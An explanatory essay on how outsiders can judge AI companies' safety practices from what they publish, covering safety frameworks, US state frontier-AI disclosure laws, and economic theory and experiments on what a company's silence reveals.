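# Judging AI companies' safety practices from what they publish

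## What outsiders can see of a company's safety work

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French firm Mistral, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. Regulators, customers, researchers and the public have an interest in how carefully these companies test their models, guard them against theft and misuse, and respond when something goes wrong. Hardly any of these outsiders can watch that work, so they rely largely on what the companies publish. The companies decide most of what gets published, so outsiders also have to decide what to make of missing documents.

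Anthropic publishes a safety framework, which is a company's document on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Z.ai has published no framework. This difference alone doesn't establish that Anthropic is the safer company, though it may well be. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies twice a year, describes Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed, and its reviewers grade Anthropic much higher than Z.ai. But the index also credits Z.ai with some meaningful incident-response infrastructure and with measures against threats from the models it uses internally, so some safety work goes on there without a public framework. It criticises Anthropic for retreating, in the latest version of its framework, from an earlier commitment to pause. The institute also cannot verify that Anthropic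 does what its framework describes.

### Practice, transparency, policy quality and implementation

Much of the confusion comes from using "safety policy" to mean several different things. Practice is what a company does internally, whether or not it has written this down or published it. Transparency is how much of its policies and practice a company lets outsiders see. Policy quality is how well a policy would protect people if the company followed it, and implementation is whether the company follows it.

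A company might have a rule that an outside group must test every new model for help with biological weapons before release. Publishing the rule is transparency, and giving the testers the model in time is implementation. The quality of the rule depends on its details. If the testers get two days and have no say over the release, the company could follow the rule exactly without protecting anyone. Another company might have no such rule but a security team that brings in outside testers for every new model anyway. Its practice is good, but it has no rule whose implementation can be assessed.

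The Future of Life Institute scores a company's whistleblowing on three separate indicators: how much of the system is public, how good the policy is, and the company's reporting culture and track record. A single score would have hidden the contrast at Meta, where the institute's reviewers found the quality of the policy reasonable but noted that Meta had undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

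### Which companies look alike from outside

Leave policy quality aside for a moment and cross practice with publication. There are four kinds of company.

| | Policy published | No policy published |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong practice** | A careful company whose document roughly matches its work | A careful company that keeps its rules internal, or works carefully without written rules |
| **Weak practice** | A careless company with a respectable document | A careless company with nothing to show |

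Outsiders want to know how careful an AI company is about safety, but they have to judge from what it publishes. Two companies can publish similar material even though one is careful and the other isn't.

Careful and careless companies are harder to tell apart when they publish no safety policy. If a company does publish one, readers can at least judge the quality of the text and check whether the company keeps its specific promises. They can easily see whether it published test results on the day of release, as promised, but it is much harder to catch it breaking a promise to take "appropriate measures". If a company publishes no policy, readers can't tell whether it has an internal one. It may also be silent for reasons that have little to do with how careful it is. The Future of Life Institute therefore gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, so that they don't judge Chinese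 companies by assumptions formed in the United States and Europe, where voluntary self-governance and public documentation are customary.

The institute acknowledges that this problem affects its own grades. In the limitations section of the Summer 2026 index, it writes that because companies control what they disclose, it is hard to tell apart "poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". Its researchers chose indicators partly based on whether they could find evidence that distinguishes one company from another. For example, they wanted to assess what companies spend on protecting model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model, which a thief could copy), but companies rarely disclose that. The index instead covers a different question, how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models.

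The institute also has to assume that official company reports are truthful. I think this assumption matters more than it seems to, because the errors it causes are mostly in the same direction.

Judging companies by what they publish gives a careless company with a respectable document more credit than a careful company that publishes nothing. The index's safety benchmarks avoid this problem because outsiders can run them on a released model without the company's help. But they measure only the product and don't show how the company tests and guards its models before release.

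### The documents and their purposes

A safety framework is a plan that companies publish under various names, such as "preparedness framework" or "responsible scaling policy". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) set out what a good one should contain, borrowing from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The company should explain how it looks for risks, including ones nobody has yet listed, and state how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It should also name its safeguards in advance and make clear who decides and who checks the decision.

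This scheme centres on an if-then rule. The company picks a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of weapons knowledge, and a measurable standard for its safeguards. If the model reaches the danger level, the safeguards must meet the standard, and if they can't, the company pauses development or deployment until they do. Existing frameworks are narrower than this ideal. According to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), they concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities and models acting autonomously. Frameworks describe what companies intend to do, so even a perfect one is evidence of the quality of a company's policy and only indirect evidence of its practice.

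A model report, also called a system card or model card, accompanies a particular model and describes its tests and safeguards. It is the closest thing to a public account of how a company implements its framework, because readers can compare the tests in the report with those in the framework. But the company writes the report itself, and Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that evaluation reports omit details, which makes them hard to interpret.

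Whistleblowing policies set out how employees can raise concerns and what protects them from retaliation. These policies are especially useful to outsiders because employees are best placed to compare a company's documents with its conduct. Incident disclosures describe what went wrong and can show how a safeguard performed under real conditions, which a plan can't. However, outsiders usually learn only of incidents that the company noticed and chose to report, or that someone else exposed.

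Surveys fill some of the remaining gaps. For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute sent companies 35 questions on subjects such as whistleblowing, external testing and the internal use of models, and published the answers in full. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Z.ai's reply shows that a company that is silent in one place may share information in another. The answers are the companies' own accounts, and the institute could not check them independently.

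### From voluntary pledges to legal duties

Until recently, companies published all of this by choice. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to write safety frameworks for evaluating and managing severe risks. By November 2025, Bengio and colleagues had counted twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

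In September 2025, California turned part of this custom into law by enacting SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its legislature had found that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. New York and Illinois followed with laws that use much of the same text. All three laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. They impose heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

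| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 (first-chamber text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Public | Framework; transparency report with each new model | The same, plus a state list of large developers that have filed a disclosure statement | The same as New York, plus a redacted audit report |
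| Only to an authority | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use, to the Office of Emergency Services | The same, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The same, to the state emergency management agency; incident reports also to the Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

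As of October 2026, only California's law is in force. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives its starting date in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final, amended version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies its yearly independent audit as the main difference from the other two laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms the staggered dates.

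California's SB 53, reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic facts such as contact details, release date, languages and intended uses, not safety results.

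These provisions define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons, taking certain actions unsupervised, such as a cyberattack, or escaping control. The definition doesn't cover a chatbot that contributes to one user's death. A company can therefore publish everything the provisions require about catastrophic risk and still tell the public little about more ordinary harms.

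Some of the most interesting material is not public. AGORA's text defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only in-house. Instead, it sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries and reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from public-records requests. Companies must file the incident reports within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The public gets anonymised, aggregated information about incidents once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

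Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Readers learn more from a marked redaction than from an unmarked omission, because the company has acknowledged that the missing material exists.

SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal whistleblowing channel for employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and to give anyone who reports through it a monthly update. Developers must also notify these employees of their rights, but they don't have to make their whistleblowing policies public.

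These laws do a good deal for transparency, less for implementation, and least for policy quality. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" its framework as well as publish it, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its own rules or makes a materially false statement about following them. Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation of a company's own framework remains legally unclear. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" its thresholds and safeguards, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, but neither law sets the thresholds. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California's wording here. The company still writes the rules by which the state will judge it,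 which gives it some reason to keep them loose.

The European Union relies more on disclosure to a regulator. Since August 2, 2025, its AI Act has placed legal obligations on providers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks. Providers can show that they comply by signing the accompanying Code of Practice, which is voluntary. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, whereas California requires large developers to publish theirs on a website. The AI Office may therefore hold frameworks that the public has not seen.

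What a missing framework means now depends partly on which of these thresholds a company meets. A large frontier developer subject to SB 53 is breaking the law if it has no framework on its website. A frontier developer below the $500 million revenue line must still publish basic facts about each new model, but none of the three state laws requires it to publish a framework or safety results. If all of a developer's models took less computing power to train than the laws specify, they don't require it to publish anything. To draw a conclusion when a company lawfully publishes nothing, an outsider needs some account of why a company with good practices would not disclose them.

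## What theory says silence should tell us

A missing safety policy is evidence about a company's practice only if careful and careless companies differ in how often they publish one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how strong that evidence is.

Suppose 50 of 100 AI companies have strong safety practices and 50 have weak ones, and that 80% of the strong companies and 40% of the weak ones publish a safety policy. Then 40 strong and 20 weak companies have a published policy, and 10 strong and 30 weak companies don't. Before checking for a policy, an outsider who knows nothing else about a company should estimate a 50% chance that its practices are strong. That estimate should fall to 25% (10 in 40) if the company hasn't published one and rise to about 67% (40 in 60) if it has.

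Silence changes the estimate more than publication does because fewer companies are silent. The revised estimates for all 100 companies must still average 50%, the original estimate, so the smaller group's estimate must be further from 50%.

Now suppose that publishing is unusual, and only 30% of strong companies and 20% of weak ones do it. Then 35 strong and 40 weak companies would have no published policy, so silence would lower the chance of strong practice only slightly, from 50% to about 47%.

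| Strong companies that publish | Weak companies that publish | Chance of strong practice, if silent | Chance of strong practice, if published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 25% | 67% |
| 30% | 20% | 47% | 60% |
| 98% | 90% | 17% | 52% |

How strongly a company's silence counts as evidence about its safety practices depends on the ratio between the rates at which weak and strong companies stay silent. If 98% of companies with strong practices and 90% of those with weak ones publish, the publication rates are close, but a weak company is five times as likely to be silent (10% against 2%). Silence is then a bad sign, while publication means very little because nearly every company publishes.

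An outsider has to compare a silent company with others in the same position. Public documentation of this kind is less customary in China, so companies there probably seldom publish a framework whether or not their safety practices are good, and a missing one is weak evidence of poor practices. A missing framework would be much stronger evidence at one of the largest American developers, since nearly all of them publish one.

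Other knowledge about the company still counts. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds of strong practice by the ratio of the two silence rates. In the example where 80% of companies with strong practice publish and 40% of those with weak practice do, the silence rates are 20% and 60%, so the ratio is one third. If other good evidence had already put the chance of strong practice at 90%, or odds of nine to one, silence would cut the odds to three to one, which is still a 75% chance.

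Several omissions by the same company may not be separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a company has no published framework or whistleblowing policy and also ignores a survey. Multiplying the odds of strong practice by one third for each omission would lower the probability from 50% to below 4%. That calculation is valid only if the omissions are independent, given how careful the company is. If a single cause explains all three, such as a lawyer who advises against publishing anything, the second and third add hardly any evidence to the first.

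### Why almost every company should publish

Nobody knows how often companies with strong and weak safety practices actually publish, because measuring this would require knowing which companies are which. Economists have instead worked out how often each kind would publish if it acted in its own interest. Under ideal conditions, all but the worst companies would publish, a result economists call unravelling.

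*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains what silence reveals using boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and can write that number or a minimum on the label, or leave it blank, but can't lie. If the label is blank, sensible buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". A label that says "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven.

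The same reasoning applies to safety practice under Grossman's conditions. Suppose each company has a score from 0 to 100 for its practice, with every score equally common. The company knows its score and wants outsiders to think highly of its practice, since that attracts customers and reassures regulators.

If no company published its score, outsiders would assume the average, 50, for all of them. Every company above 50 would then gain by publishing. Once those companies have published, the silent ones have scores between 0 and 50, and outsiders assume an average of 25. This gives every company above 25 a reason to publish, which lowers the assumed score to 12.5, and so on. The process stops only when a company at the cut-off, with score T, does equally well either way:

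T = average score of the silent companies = T/2

The only solution is T = 0. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, teaching slides from Stanford University, proves that the same result holds whenever scores vary continuously over a range, however common each score is. The average of the scores below a cut-off is always lower than the cut-off, so the best of the silent companies always wants to disclose its score.

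The same argument applies to vague statements. If a company with good practice and one with poor practice published the same noncommittal sentence, outsiders would rate both as average, and the good company would get a better rating by publishing exactly what it does. By this logic, readers of a framework should take "we may involve outside testers" to mean that the company has promised no outside testing. They can reach this conclusion without previous experience of the company by asking which companies would benefit from such wording.

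*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that any information the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything that matters to the purchase.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each omitted fact is no better than the weakest one reported. Model reports can usefully be read the same way. If a company ran a hundred tests and describes ten, the reader should expect the other ninety to look no better than the least flattering of the ten. The reader still doesn't learn how much worse the omitted results are, so this falls well short of full disclosure.

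Unravelling depends on several assumptions:

- Disclosure costs the company nothing.
- The company can't lie, and outsiders can verify what it discloses.
- Outsiders know that the company has something to disclose.
- Outsiders care about the information, agree on what counts as good, and draw the sceptical conclusion from silence.

If all of these assumptions held for AI companies, a law against lying would be enough. In Grossman's model, forcing sellers to disclose adds nothing to such a law, because they volunteer the information anyway. The uneven reporting that led California to pass SB 53 suggests that at least one assumption fails in this industry.

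### When publishing has a cost

*Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) studied sellers who have to pay to disclose, as did the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia a year later. Suppose publishing costs a company the equivalent of 10 points on the 100-point scale. A company scoring 15 would be left with 5 if it published, so it may prefer to stay silent and let outsiders take it for an average silent company.

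To find the cut-off, Smith again looks for the company that does equally well either way. Publishing gives it its own score minus the cost, and silence gives it the average score of all silent companies:

T − 10 = T/2, so T = 20

Companies that score below 20 stay silent. Outsiders correctly assume that a silent company scores 10 on average, and a company at exactly 20 gets 10 points whether it publishes or stays silent. The cut-off in this example is always twice the cost of publishing.

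| Cost of publishing | Companies that stay silent | Average score of the silent companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only a company at 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Those below 20 | 10 |
| 25 | Those below 50 | 25 |
| 40 | Those below 80 | 40 |
| 50 or more | All | 50 |

With a cost of 10, silence is strong evidence against a company, since every company in the better half publishes. With a cost of 40, four fifths of companies are silent, and their average is only slightly lower than that of all companies, at 40 compared with 50. An outsider can therefore attribute a company's silence to cost only if the cost is large compared with what the company would gain from a better reputation.

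Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises two results of Verrecchia's. The cut-off rises with the cost of disclosure, but it falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts the company more. Much of the evidence about AI safety is imprecise. For example, two experts can read the same weapons-knowledge test and disagree about how dangerous the model is. A company loses less by withholding such a result than by withholding an audited profit figure, so silence about it is a weaker sign of bad news.

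Publishing safety practices may expose an AI company to liability. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, so the threat of a fine for not following its framework affects what a large developer promises more than whether it publishes. A smaller company that publishes voluntarily may still worry that customers or courts will hold it to its promises.

Liability is also a greater risk for careless companies, because they are more likely to break their promises. Suppose the risk from publishing is equal to 5 points for companies above 50 and 40 points for those below. All the companies above 50 then publish and the rest stay silent, so silence identifies weak practice perfectly. Liability for broken promises could therefore make silence more informative. But a careless company can avoid most of the risk by publishing a policy too vague to break.

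Silence should worry outsiders less when the reason for it may be security. Disclosure mostly harms careful companies, because a company has to have elaborate protection for its model weights before it has details of that protection that would help a thief. But security is a reason to withhold particulars, such as the layout of a network or the exact questions in a bioweapons test. It doesn't stop a company from publishing who decides on a release, or that an outside firm has checked its defences. Security explains redactions in a framework much better than a missing framework, and it is hardly relevant to a whistleblowing policy.

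Competition can also raise the cost of disclosure. Smith distinguishes good news that discourages rivals from good news that encourages them. If a company has made progress that its rivals can't copy, publishing it impresses investors and may persuade rivals to produce less, so the company has good reason to disclose it. If the news shows that the whole market is promising, it attracts competitors, and the company may keep quiet. Safety documents can contain both kinds of news. A report that a new model has crossed a danger threshold also shows competitors that such a capability is now within reach, while a policy that protects employees from retaliation gives them almost no useful information.

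Writing a safety framework, running the tests behind it and keeping it up to date cost roughly the same whether a company has fifty employees or five thousand. For a small developer, the cut-off for publishing may therefore be so high that silence means very little. But a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue can't plausibly claim to lack the staff to write a safety policy.

Smith notes that in these models disclosure doesn't change what companies earn on average, because a better rating for one company means a worse rating for those that stay silent. As a group, companies would save money by committing never to disclose. Jovanovic concludes that a free market produces more disclosure than is good for society and that the government should subsidise sales without disclosure.

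This conclusion doesn't transfer well to AI safety. Jovanovic warned that his results seemed to depend on misrepresentation being impossible, and Smith points out that disclosure may benefit third parties. A published safety method can help other developers protect their users, and a published test result can warn people who never bought the product. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses doesn't count those benefits.

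### When outsiders don't know whether there is anything to publish

Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but outsiders are often less sure that an AI company has a written policy or usable test results. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would change a company's share price but not its future earnings. The paper's best-known explanation is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news, and a manager with no news can't prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended the idea.

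Suppose there is an even chance that a company has evidence it could publish about its own practice, and that publishing costs nothing. A company without evidence has to stay silent. Its practice is on average no better or worse than other companies', so its expected score is 50. A company with evidence publishes if its score is above a cut-off T.

The silent companies are therefore a mixture. Half of all companies have no evidence and average 50. Of the other half, a share of T/100 stays silent, with an average score of T/2. As before, a company at the cut-off must do equally well by publishing, so T equals the average score of this mixture:

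T = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × T/100 × T/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × T/100)

Multiplying out gives T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, and the positive solution is T = 100(√2 − 1), or about 41.

An outsider who finds nothing published lowers the estimate of a company's score only from 50 to 41, because about 71% of silent companies have nothing to publish and the rest are hiding poor scores. Publishing carries no penalty in this example, yet silence is about as uninformative as it would be if publishing carried a 40-point penalty and every company had evidence.

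The cut-off falls as outsiders become more certain that a company has evidence. In the same calculation, it is 24 if only 10% of companies lack evidence and 9, close to full unravelling, if 1% do. Anything that convinces outsiders that a company must have a document therefore makes withholding it more damaging to the company.

SB 53 requires large developers to have an internal channel for whistleblowers. If a large developer publishes nothing about whistleblowing, outsiders can't explain its silence by supposing that it has no procedure, unless they think it is breaking the law. A start-up that the law doesn't cover might be silent for that reason, since it may handle complaints informally and have nothing in writing.

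The assumption that companies without evidence are average is less plausible in AI safety than in accounting. A manager who hasn't yet received next year's sales figures has done nothing wrong, but a company that has no results because it never tested its model for dangerous capabilities has weak safety practices for that reason. Suppose companies without evidence average 30 instead of 50. An outsider would then expect a score of 40 before knowing whether a company publishes anything, and about 26 after learning that it publishes nothing.

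Sometimes a company runs tests and learns little from them. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* uses the example of a seller whose product tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces a good result and says nothing after a bad one. Buyers can't tell a bad result from an inconclusive one, so the seller of a poor product has a slightly better reputation than it deserves. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are often inconclusive too, because a model may fail a task under one set of tools and instructions and pass it under another. A company can reduce the ambiguity by announcing its tests in advance. If it later publishes no result for one of them, readers know that it either skipped the test or withheld the outcome.

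Deciding which explanation fits a silence is partly common sense. Smith recommends looking at disclosure costs where managers clearly have the information, as when companies black out passages in contracts they must file with regulators. Doubt about whether the information exists fits cases such as drug trials, where outsiders can't predict when results will arrive. A marked redaction in a safety framework is like a redacted contract, so the reader should ask how publishing the missing passage might hurt the company.

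Later events can also reveal that a company had been withholding information. Jung and Kwon consider investors who learn bad news from another source. If managers then release information showing that things are less bad than feared, investors can conclude that the managers had been withholding it. Similarly, an AI company that releases a detailed, clearly older security policy the day after a public scandal shows that it had chosen not to publish the policy earlier. The company must have thought the policy was good enough to release after the scandal, but before then it apparently thought that the policy wasn't good enough or that publishing it would do it too much harm.

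### When the best companies don't bother

In the theories so far, strong companies have at least as much reason to publish as weak ones, unless they would lose more by giving up secrecy. *Too cool for school?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) describes countersignalling, in which the very best stay silent on purpose. Countersignalling requires a separate, imperfect source of information about quality. Middling companies signal to set themselves apart from poor ones, while the best rely on the separate information to distinguish them, so their silence is a sign of confidence.

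An example with invented numbers shows how this is possible. In it, weak, middling and strong companies are equally common. Outsiders also see an independent but sometimes mistaken report on each company. Publishing a convincing policy costs a weak company much more than the others, because it would have to build the safeguards first.

| Practice | Rating if outsiders knew the truth | Cost of publishing | Chance of a good independent report |
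|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 70 | 10% |
| Middling | 50 | 5 | 40% |
| Strong | 100 | 5 | 90% |

Suppose outsiders expect only middling companies to publish. They then rate any company that publishes a policy at 50. Silent companies with a good report include nine strong ones for every weak one, so outsiders rate them at 90. By the same reasoning, they rate silent companies with a bad report at 10.

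A strong company can expect 82 points from silence (90% of 90 plus 10% of 10) and 45 from publishing, so it stays silent. A middling company can expect 42 from silence and 45 from publishing, so it publishes. A weak company can expect 18 from silence and would do worse by publishing, so it also stays silent. No company wants to change its behaviour, and the outsiders' expectations are correct.

In this example, half the silent companies are strong and half are weak, so silence alone doesn't show whether a company's practice is above or below the middle. An outsider has to look at the independent report to find out.

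But with the same numbers, there can also be an ordinary outcome in which strong and middling companies both publish and outsiders assume that any silent company is weak. A strong company then expects about 77 points from publishing and none from silence. Countersignalling is therefore possible in theory, but a silent company can credibly claim to be too good to need a policy only if outsiders already expect strong companies to stay silent.

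Audiences have little reason to expect countersignalling with AI safety frameworks, because independent information about companies' practices is so poor. Outsiders can test a released model, but they rarely see how a company secures its weights or treats an employee who objects to a launch. If a careful company stays silent on those subjects, outsiders have little else to distinguish it from a careless one. Countersignalling is more plausible for minor documents from a company with a long public record, because one more page would hardly change anyone's opinion.

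### When readers can't check the text

The apple seller's label is informative because the buyer can open the box and count. Grossman contrasts this with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Patients can't check the claim, partly because nobody has defined "best", so every doctor can make it. Economists call a free, unverifiable claim like this "cheap talk".

A careless company can write "safety is central to everything we do" as easily as a careful one. Suppose 90% of companies with strong safety practices and 85% of those with weak ones would publish a policy made up of such sentences. Publication would then raise the chance that a company's practices are strong from 50% to about 51%. If both groups were equally willing to publish the policy, its publication wouldn't change the estimate at all. A polished policy of this kind therefore gives outsiders little reason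 to feel reassured.

Outsiders can check some of the promises in most safety policies, so these policies are more than cheap talk. For example, an outside tester can confirm that it had access to the model. A company that makes only promises nobody can check has disclosed very little, even if its policy is long.

Penalties for lying help somewhat. Under SB 53, a large developer that claims to have run a test it didn't run takes a real legal risk. But penalties deter only lies that somebody might discover, not claims too vague to be false.

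Grossman's other remedy is the warranty. A buyer can't judge how well a car was built but can easily see when it breaks down, so the manufacturer can promise to pay for breakdowns. That promise costs a maker of bad cars much more than a maker of good ones. In Grossman's model the seller offers complete cover, so the buyer is equally well off whether or not the product fails. Buyers would take anything less as a sign of lower quality, because a seller of high-quality goods loses nothing by offering the full warranty. Grossman compares this to a lawyer who asks for $10,000 after a victory and $1,000 after a defeat. The client learns more from that offer than from a long account of the lawyer's earlier cases.

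An AI company could do something similar for ordinary failures, such as paying customers whose data it leaks. For the catastrophic risks in safety frameworks, this mostly wouldn't work. Even a reckless company might never cause a catastrophe, so years without one are weak evidence of safety, and the damage from one could exceed everything the company owns. A promise to pay would therefore cost a careless company hardly more than a careful one. The nearest workable substitute is a promise about something outsiders can observe earlier, such as giving a named auditor access to internal records by a fixed date.

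### When readers don't react

Milgrom's salesman earns a commission on every unit, so the buyer's opinion of the product affects his income. AI companies earn most of their money from customers who choose a model for its capabilities and price. If those customers ignore safety documents, even a careful company gains little by publishing one, so a company's silence is weak evidence that it is careless.

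In one possible outcome of Milgrom's model, the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman makes only uninformative ones, and neither can do better by changing course alone. Milgrom set this outcome aside as unnatural, because a buyer who received a precise and useful report would surely act on it. This is reasonable for someone about to spend their own money, but less so for an AI company's customer, who bears only a tiny part of the risk if a model helps someone make a weapon. Investors, prospective employees and governments have stronger reasons to read the documents, so pressure to publish probably comes mainly from them.

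These audiences may also want different things. *Private disclosure* (De Meza, 1984) found that a truthful monopolist with identical, rational customers never withholds socially valuable information if disclosure is free. If customers have different preferences and no common ranking from better to worse, the seller may reveal too little. AI companies' audiences differ in this way over the rules for when a model refuses a request. Strict rules please a regulator worried about misuse and annoy a security researcher who needs help with dangerous code. A company might keep the rules vague to avoid losing either, and a sceptical reader can't simply assume the worst, because the two audiences disagree about which rules would be worse.

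Companies have less room to use this excuse for withholding a whistleblowing policy, since few people outside management prefer weak protection from retaliation. A large developer also has little basis for citing security or a shortage of staff. The absence of a published policy should therefore count fairly heavily against a large company, provided that careful companies of the same kind publish theirs.

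Even then, the theory only describes what outsiders would conclude if they reasoned perfectly about the company's motives. Unravelling starts when outsiders think less of companies that stay silent. If real readers are more trusting than Grossman's or Milgrom's buyers, a company with poor practice may lose little by staying silent. Researchers have used laboratory experiments to test how sceptical people are.

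## How people read silence, and whether disclosure tracks performance

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a laboratory game to test how people read silence. A sender learns a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and can either show it to a receiver or stay silent, but can't lie. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, while senders earn more for high guesses, whatever the true number. Players get a new random partner each round, so nobody can build a reputation for openness.

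In theory, only a sender with the lowest number, 1, has no reason to show it, so receivers should guess 1 whenever they see nothing. In the experiment, senders showed high numbers and hid low ones, but many receivers guessed too high when they saw nothing, so hiding a low number made sense. Senders predicted the receivers' guesses accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions.

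As a hypothetical example, suppose receivers guess 2.5 when a sender stays silent. Senders with a 1 or a 2 then do better by staying silent, and senders with a 3 or more do better by showing their number. The silent senders average 1.5, so receivers overrate them by one point. Receivers do mark silent senders down from 3, the average of all five numbers, but not by enough.

Jin and colleagues found this excess trust among receivers who didn't get repeated feedback. When receivers learned the true number after each round, their guesses after a silence moved closer to the truth. Readers of AI safety documents mostly get no such feedback. Someone who assumes that a silent company protects its model weights reasonably well may never find out whether that was right.

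### What trusting readers do to the meaning of silence

Take the earlier example of companies with scores from 0 to 100, in which publishing costs nothing and every company has something to publish. Suppose a share *n* of readers treats a silent company as average and gives it 50, while the rest correctly work out the average score of the silent companies. At the cut-off T, a company does equally well by publishing or staying silent:

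T = 50*n* + (1 − *n*) × T/2, so T = 100*n*/(1 + *n*)

| Share of trusting readers | Companies that stay silent | True average of the silent companies | Average rating they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only a company at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | Those below 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 50% | Those below 33 | 17 | 33 |
| All | Those below 50 | 25 | 50 |

Trusting readers make it worthwhile for mediocre companies to stay silent, which raises the average of the silent group. A careful reader should therefore rate a silent company higher than full unravelling would suggest, but lower than most other readers do. If half the readers are trusting, the right estimate is 17 rather than 0, and the average reader's estimate is 33.

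A law that forces companies to publish doesn't remove the problem if they can choose how to present the information. In *Complex Disclosure* (2022), Jin, Luca and Martin ran another experiment in which senders had to report truthfully but could make their reports needlessly complicated. Senders did so more than half the time and benefited, because receivers made systematic mistakes when reading the complicated reports. Length alone is therefore no reason to trust a company more, although a 200-page model report may be long because the tests were thorough.

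### Films without reviews

Film studios and their audiences have more at stake than laboratory players, and more experience of the game. Studios usually show a film to critics well before its release, but they sometimes withhold it, which the trade calls a "cold opening". *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) examines all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios withheld 163 of them from critics.

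The films withheld from critics were much worse, averaging about 21 on a percentile scale of critics' ratings, compared with about 53 for the others. If audiences had drawn the right conclusion from the missing reviews, a withheld film should have earned about as much as an equally bad film that critics had reviewed in advance. Brown and colleagues used a regression to compare films of similar quality, budget, advertising, genre and number of cinemas, and found that withheld films earned roughly 23% more on their opening weekend and 34% more over their whole American run.

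Brown, Camerer and Lovallo reached a similar result in an earlier paper, *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), which associated cold openings with 10% to 30% more American box-office revenue across 1,303 films. They also found that viewers rated the withheld films lower than critics' scores would predict, which suggests that the viewers had expected too much.

Neither paper shows that withholding a film from critics causes it to earn more. Studios choose which films to withhold, and horror and suspense films are heavily overrepresented among them. The regression adjusts for genre but can't adjust for everything a studio knows about its audience. Brown and colleagues point out that an acclaimed film would probably gain nothing from being withheld.

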